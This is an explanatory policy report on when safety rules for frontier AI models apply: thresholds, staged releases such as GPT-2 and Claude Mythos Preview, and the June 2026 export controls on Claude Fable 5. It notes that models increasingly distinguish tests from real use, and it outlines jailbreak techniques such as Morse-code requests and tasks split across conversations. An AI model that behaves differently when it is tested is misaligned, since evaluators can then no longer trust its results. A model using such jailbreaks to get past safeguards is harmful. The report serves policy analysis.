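# When safety rules for frontier AI models are set: before or after release

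## What a model release is and when rules can apply to it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, but other American companies and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. Governments and developers have written rules about what should happen before or after a model is released to the public. These rules cover which tests to run, what to publish and which dangers should keep a model off the market. They can be set before or after the models they apply to are released. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to take Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, away from the public after its release.

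The same think tank calls "frontier" a moving, relative benchmark, which makes it awkward to write into law. One remedy is to define the term with a fixed time window. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. It also quotes a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under either definition, the group of covered models changes every year without anyone amending the law. But a developer cannot be certain during training that its model will qualify.

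### From training to general release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and keeps testing until the model does what the company wants. Finally, engineers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content.

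The company now has a working product but no customers, and it often becomes the model's first user. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal use as a stage with its own protections. During research, the company confines a model to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Once staff start to use the model, the company tests its behaviour and monitors it closely. It adds protection against large-scale misuse when outsiders get access.

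Outside testers may see the model during this process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. Next there may be a limited preview for selected users only, and then general release to any customer or member of the public. Developers can skip a step, and the steps often overlap.

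The phrase "before release" is ambiguous when a model is in limited preview, because some people outside the company can use it but most people cannot. If a law requires a test before release without defining "release", a developer could run the preview first, test the model afterwards, and claim to have complied.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Most leading models are hosted, which means the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests over the internet through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The developer can withdraw the model from some or all users by no longer answering their requests, and it can fix a fault for everyone at once.

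Users of an open-weight model download the weights and run the model themselves. Code and model sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users. Deletion does not stop anyone who has already saved the file or who finds it reposted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer could not recall those either, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

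The difference extends to safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. Some people have written the request in Morse code, and others have split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and asked for each in a separate conversation. One initiative that Bengio and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Since people keep finding new jailbreaks, a safeguard that passed its tests in March may fail in May. The developer of a hosted model can respond by updating the classifier, but the owner of a downloaded copy can delete the classifier or retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer will probably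 never know.

Open weights also have large benefits. Researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars can study a capable model, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it without sending private data to anyone. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds and an authority withdraws a hosted model because of something it can do, a model with a similar ability may be available to download only months later.

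### Points at which a rule can take hold

Before training there is no model to test, so a rule can only apply to the developer's plans, such as how much computing power it will use and how it will protect the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that plans for large training runs should trigger audits or risk assessments in advance, and that developers who refuse oversight should lose access to the newest chips. A rule can also interrupt training that has already begun. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

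Few legal rules cover developers' internal use of AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares AI with medicines. A drug company must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, so the regulator can follow a product long before it goes on sale. Outsiders have no similar view of AI models used in-house. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. Charnock and colleagues, however, point to periodic private reports under newer rules in California, New York and the EU. The gap matters because a model that helps to build its successor can have serious effects without ever being released, and duties that begin at release would not cover those effects.

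Rules that apply just before release have the advantage that there is a finished model to examine and the developer still controls every copy. The strictest version is licensing, under which an authority must approve the model first. A milder version requires certain tests or advance notice but leaves the release decision to the company. Both versions depend on the quality of the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

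Rules that apply at release usually require disclosure. The developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. Disclosure doesn't stop a release by itself, but it gives outsiders a record they can use to hold the company to what it said.

After release, an authority can order a recall, impose a fine or demand reports of serious incidents, and people who have suffered harm can sue. By then the public has used the model and much more is known about it. Recalling a hosted model ends further use but cannot undo earlier harm. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model cannot be recalled, so the remaining remedies are mostly fines and damages. Fines and lawsuits can still influence a release in advance if the developer expects them and knows what conduct will lead to them. A penalty under a standard written after release gives the developer much less guidance.

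### Four dates

Four dates help establish whether the rule or the model came first in each case: when the standard was written, when it became binding, when an authority gained the power to enforce it, and when the developer released the model. A voluntary standard may have no binding or enforcement date.

A hypothetical example shows how the dates can differ. A legislature passes a law requiring developers to test whether a frontier model helps people break into computer systems and to publish the result before general release. A company then releases a model without doing the test.

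| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2030 | The legislature passes the law and so writes the standard |
| 1 July 2030 | Binding date: the duty to test begins |
| 1 October 2030 | The company releases its model untested |
| 1 July 2031 | Enforcement date: an agency can investigate and fine |

The duty took effect three months before the release, so the company broke the law on 1 October. The agency could do nothing about it until its power to punish breaches began the following July, nine months after the release. Whether it could then fine the company for the earlier breach would depend on how the legislature had worded the law. The agency might still get a hosted model withdrawn, but copies of an open-weight model would have had nine months to spread.

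Small changes to the dates alter the result. If the company had released the model on 1 June 2030, it would not have breached the law, even though the law had been public since January. Legislatures also often leave technical detail to an agency. If the agency in this example had published its approved test in December 2030, the duty would have been set before the release, but the company would not have had the method for meeting it until afterwards.

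The EU AI Act has a similar built-in delay. It entered into force in 2024, but the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert review of the same name.

### Thresholds based on computing power

Most rules cover only some models. A threshold marks the level at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. Lawmakers have usually set it in computing power, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and extra duties then apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares this with the reporting threshold of 10^26, ten times higher, in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has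 since rescinded.

Computing power is especially useful as a measure because an estimate is available early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that data centre operators may be able to check the figure. In practice, operators mostly don't check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes rely on what developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of verification.

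A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. The same paper estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months (6 × log₂10), which is the gap between the European threshold and the old American one, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Better algorithms also get more capability from each operation, so some capable models fall below the threshold.

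Evidence of the second effect came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网 reported the disclosure in a Chinese news item, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets two conditions for training thresholds. Models below the threshold must not be dangerous, and advanced models must need large computing clusters that somebody monitors. The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the first condition, and training spread over many small sites could undermine the second.

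Models also use computing power while answering. Letting a model work longer on a problem can improve its results a good deal, yet *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold that counts this computing power. Both that paper and the California report favor keeping training thresholds as an easy first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and this seems the most that the evidence supports.

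Developers have also begun to discuss pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures and warned of drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not account for what a model gains from that later training.

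### Capability thresholds and who decides

Rules can instead depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" threshold, above which the company will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" threshold, which requires safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The company judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Capabilities like these are a much more direct measure of danger than a count of operations. But nobody can measure them until there is a model to test, so a capability threshold alone cannot determine whether a training run should start.

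A usable standard must also state which results are acceptable, as well as describe what to measure. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt a central sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and assessors compare how often each group succeeds. If the success rate is 10 per cent without the model and 15 per cent with it, the experiment cannot show whether that increase is tolerable. If nobody set the acceptable result beforehand, people will argue about it while a finished product is waiting to go on sale.

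Someone also has to make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Government can take over part of the decision, but it may start before it has a standard. The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not define the "covered frontier models" it concerned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order gave the National Security Agency and other offices until 1 August to develop a classified benchmarking process for identifying them.

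## Staged release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

In a staged release, a developer opens a finished model to a few people, watches how they use it, and widens access later. This gives a developer with no agreed standard for judging its model an option between publishing it and shelving it. Under the definition in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between stages is for researching harms and monitoring malicious use, and has no standard length. The best-known early case is OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

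### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs, though a good sample usually took a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

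In February, OpenAI promised only a public discussion in six months. It announced its plan for a staged release in a May update, when it released the second model. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Date (2019) | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Its reasons for withholding the rest |
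| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, during the nine months, OpenAI staff watched online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first press coverage, but no sign that anyone was building anything. They conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. The monitoring was therefore weak evidence about the people most able to do harm, though it was decent evidence about amateurs.

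Four outside research groups also studied the model. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found its text. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The company took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model.

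Detection went less well. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, but its November detector was only about 95 per cent accurate. On a website that receives a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them would flag 50,000 daily, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone and released the full model anyway. Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger models. This complicates staged release in general, because a lesson from one stage may not hold at the next.

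*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction to the staged release of GPT-2 among academics in the field, some of whom thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Packt Hub, a technology news site, quoted the researcher Anima Anandkumar, who accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the company for considering misuse before publication.

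By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine months of data can't show whether that was because the model had never been dangerous, as critics could argue, or because the delay had let people prepare, as OpenAI could argue.

### What a stage needs to produce a standard

Producing a standard takes more than time. The developer has to begin each stage with a question it can answer during that stage, and choose a measurement that bears on that question. It also has to set criteria in advance, one for opening the model to more people and another for restricting access again. If the developer publishes all this before the results come in, outsiders can check whether it kept to its own rule, and another company can apply the same rule to its own model.

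Before releasing a model that can attack computer systems, a developer might give outside experts 2,000 hours to try to get past the model's safeguards. It might commit to general release if they find no method that works across many kinds of attack, and to withdrawing the model if somebody finds one later. Because the number of hours is stated, people could argue that it is too low.

GPT-2's staged release addressed sensible questions and produced several measurements, but it had hardly any criteria for deciding whether to proceed. In May, OpenAI listed factors it had weighed, including ease of use, demand for the model and the chance that others would replicate it, but set no threshold for any of them. In August it added that malicious use or a partner's findings could change its plans, without specifying how much misuse or what findings would be enough. The last increase in the credibility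 scores, 0.19 points, looked small in November, but nobody had said beforehand what would count as large. The bigger increase, 0.65 points, came with the model that OpenAI had already released in August. Solaiman and colleagues recognised the gap. They had found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication and called for principled frameworks for such decisions.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

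Seven years later, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and withheld it from general release because of its ability to attack software. An attacker usually finds a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and then writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw). Anthropic's previous models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits.

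In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the second step on flaws in Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

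Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this skill, which came with general gains in coding and reasoning. A developer may therefore not know before training that a model will need a restricted stage. Most of the company's existing tests had also become too easy for the model, so the team turned to looking for unknown flaws in real software. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

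Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that its own tests showed a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

### Project Glasswing

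Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

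Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, where the work often falls to volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected many more patches, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a broader count, in which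 maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in water, power and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

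Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests and had launched without catastrophe. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on exploit-writing and vulnerability-finding separately.

For exploits, its researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted each model's score against time. Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain. Part of the dispute arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing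 partners received a stronger one. Several of the older tests were also so easy that they could not separate the best models.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in usage, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the ability to write exploits was real, but that the practical gain in finding vulnerabilities was unclear, apart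 from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

Project Glasswing could have settled the second point if some partners had run an older model on the same code with the same budget. That would have shown how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the money. Mozilla's comparison is the closest to such a test, but Anthropic did not report how much effort went into each count.

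### From a restricted model to Claude Fable 5

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for models of this class and that it would make one generally available after developing "far stronger" safeguards. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" them. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

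Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered the launch of Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards. Classifiers look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that under 5 per cent of sessions triggered the safeguards.

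The company now considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It pointed to more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). It also acknowledged that the British institute had made early progress towards one, as Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* noted.

This stage came closer to producing a standard than GPT-2's staged release had. It had a relevant measurement and a clear question about whether safeguards could hold back the model's dangerous skills. Anthropic could also reverse the release because it hosted the model. But others cannot apply "far stronger" as a criterion. The final tests may have finished in the week after 2 June, or the public statements may have lagged behind work inside the company. Without a published pass mark, outsiders could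 not tell which had happened, or whether early progress towards a universal jailbreak should have delayed the launch.

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models over a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it began drafting a common scale with other companies. Two months of restricted access had not settled that question, on which the release depended, although it had produced thousands of bug reports.

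The launch also did not depend on how many flaws defenders had fixed. It came 63 days after the April announcement, before the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw ahead of disclosure had ended for any flaw Anthropic had reported since then. That timing is defensible if the safeguards work, since they are meant to keep the public version from helping with attacks. If they fail, attackers could use the model to exploit flaws that have not been patched.

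### Tiers of trusted access

Access can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI has tiers of trusted access for GPT-5.5-Cyber, its cybersecurity model, so that the users it trusts most can do more. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, which give qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks. It assigned Glasswing members to the tier called Specialized Access. The newest model in the line is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

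Unlike a release stage, an access tier can be permanent. The developer has to decide what a hospital or a security firm must prove to get access. Those rules could become a standard for users, but they would not establish when a model is safe for everyone.

Other developers have also opened models to a limited group first. According to TechRadar, OpenAI did so with Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. Google at first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. In October 2026, when most customers still could not use it, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its general index. The index measures overall ability, so it cannot serve as the test for wider release. That test would have to measure misuse or Google's safeguards, and Google would have to commit in advance to the result required.

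### Who gets in first

Restricted access is valuable, and the developer decides who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms outside the first group of partners have to compete with those in it, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 about conflicts of interest when companies share models privately.

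In its defence, Anthropic says it chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million. The principle is reasonable, but the company still applies it to its own customers and suppliers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Such a board would also reassure auditors who fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. Until one exists, published entry rules and a right to apply would meet part of the objection.

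### Rivals and open weights

A delay is useful only while nobody else releases something similar. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field a full test case. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The seven-month lead reported by Epoch AI suggests a similar period.

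Anthropic treats this as a reason for defenders to move quickly, which is a sound but limited argument. Six months is useful if people can patch the important systems in that time, so the slow rate of open-source fixes is more worrying than the number of flaws. Rivals can also choose to wait. GROVER's developers held back the larger versions of their text generator, which was similar to GPT-2, in 2019. A student in Munich dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published its own copy, partly to show that it could be done.

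Open-weight models are harder to stage because a developer cannot return to an earlier stage after publishing the weights. OpenAI could stage GPT-2, an open-weight model, only by releasing four versions from smallest to largest. The other method is to host the model first and publish the weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Since users who have the weights can remove the safeguards, the developer must test the model without them and set a stricter criterion for the last step than for any earlier one.

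## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, and the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The department had not published any test for when a released model becomes too dangerous to leave in use.

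### From launch to withdrawal and back

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm in Washington, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask the department for its criteria |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
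| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's system card and reports that the British institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic launched the model with a warning that people would probably find more jailbreaks.

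Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass the safeguards. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

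Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that followed. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered Mythos 5, so the defenders in Project Glasswing lost their newest tool. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to depend too heavily on particular models.

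Daily talks between Anthropic and the government led to a partial reversal after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes Lutnick's second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. This suggests that by late June the department was more concerned with who could access the model than with whether it should be available at all.

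### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American technology needs an export licence. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally BIS puts an item on a public control list, and exporters check whether their product and its destination require a licence. BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation.

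BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and often precede a broader public rule. Lutnick's letter instead applied to nearly everyone who was not American.

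Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order applied equally to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada, and he did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second, from the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Members of Congress later asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same part of the Act. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

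The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer without US permanent residence copies a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, and the file never leaves California, the employer has still exported the weights to Canada.

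### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the legal question is what, if anything, crosses the border when they get an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law fits the weights best, since anyone who has them has the technology. But a control on the weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly affect customers. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

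Outputs could be controlled if they contain information necessary to develop something the regulations already control, such as software for cyberattacks. On that theory, the department could control dangerous answers but not a recipe or a tax calculation. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's order named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

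The department's case is weakest on access. The deemed-export rule applies to a foreign user in the United States only if technology is "released" to them, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover. The deemed-export rule's treatment of software is a close comparison. It covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though an expert can, with much effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source.

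The department could reply that a model's answers do reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation is also a laborious way to reconstruct something the user never received, so the object-code exclusion counts against the argument. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review finds it novel and uncertain. Under the regulations as written in June, the critics have the better argument about access.

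President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have given the department a firmer basis for controlling model weights by adding a public category for them to the control list. It would also have limited chip exports by country. President Trump's administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 because it believed the rule stifled innovation. Even if the rule had survived, the department would still have needed to explain why typing a question counts as exporting weights.

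Congress was meanwhile working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences when foreign persons use controlled technology over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In the House debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, called remote access a major loophole that existing controls did not reach. The speakers mostly had in mind Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres.

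The bill is good evidence, though not proof, that many legislators thought the power was missing. Legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and one Democratic supporter said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress on 30 July. Even if it had been in force in June, it would have settled only whether the department could regulate access. The bill's sole test for how dangerous a model or jailbreak must be is a finding by the Secretary that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

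Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded the 2018 Act and that access to a model was not a release. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, which left the legal question undecided. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, quotes its lawyer saying that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. A private letter can take effect within hours, so a government can impose a control and lift it before a judge rules on the merits.

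### Two accounts of the Amazon finding

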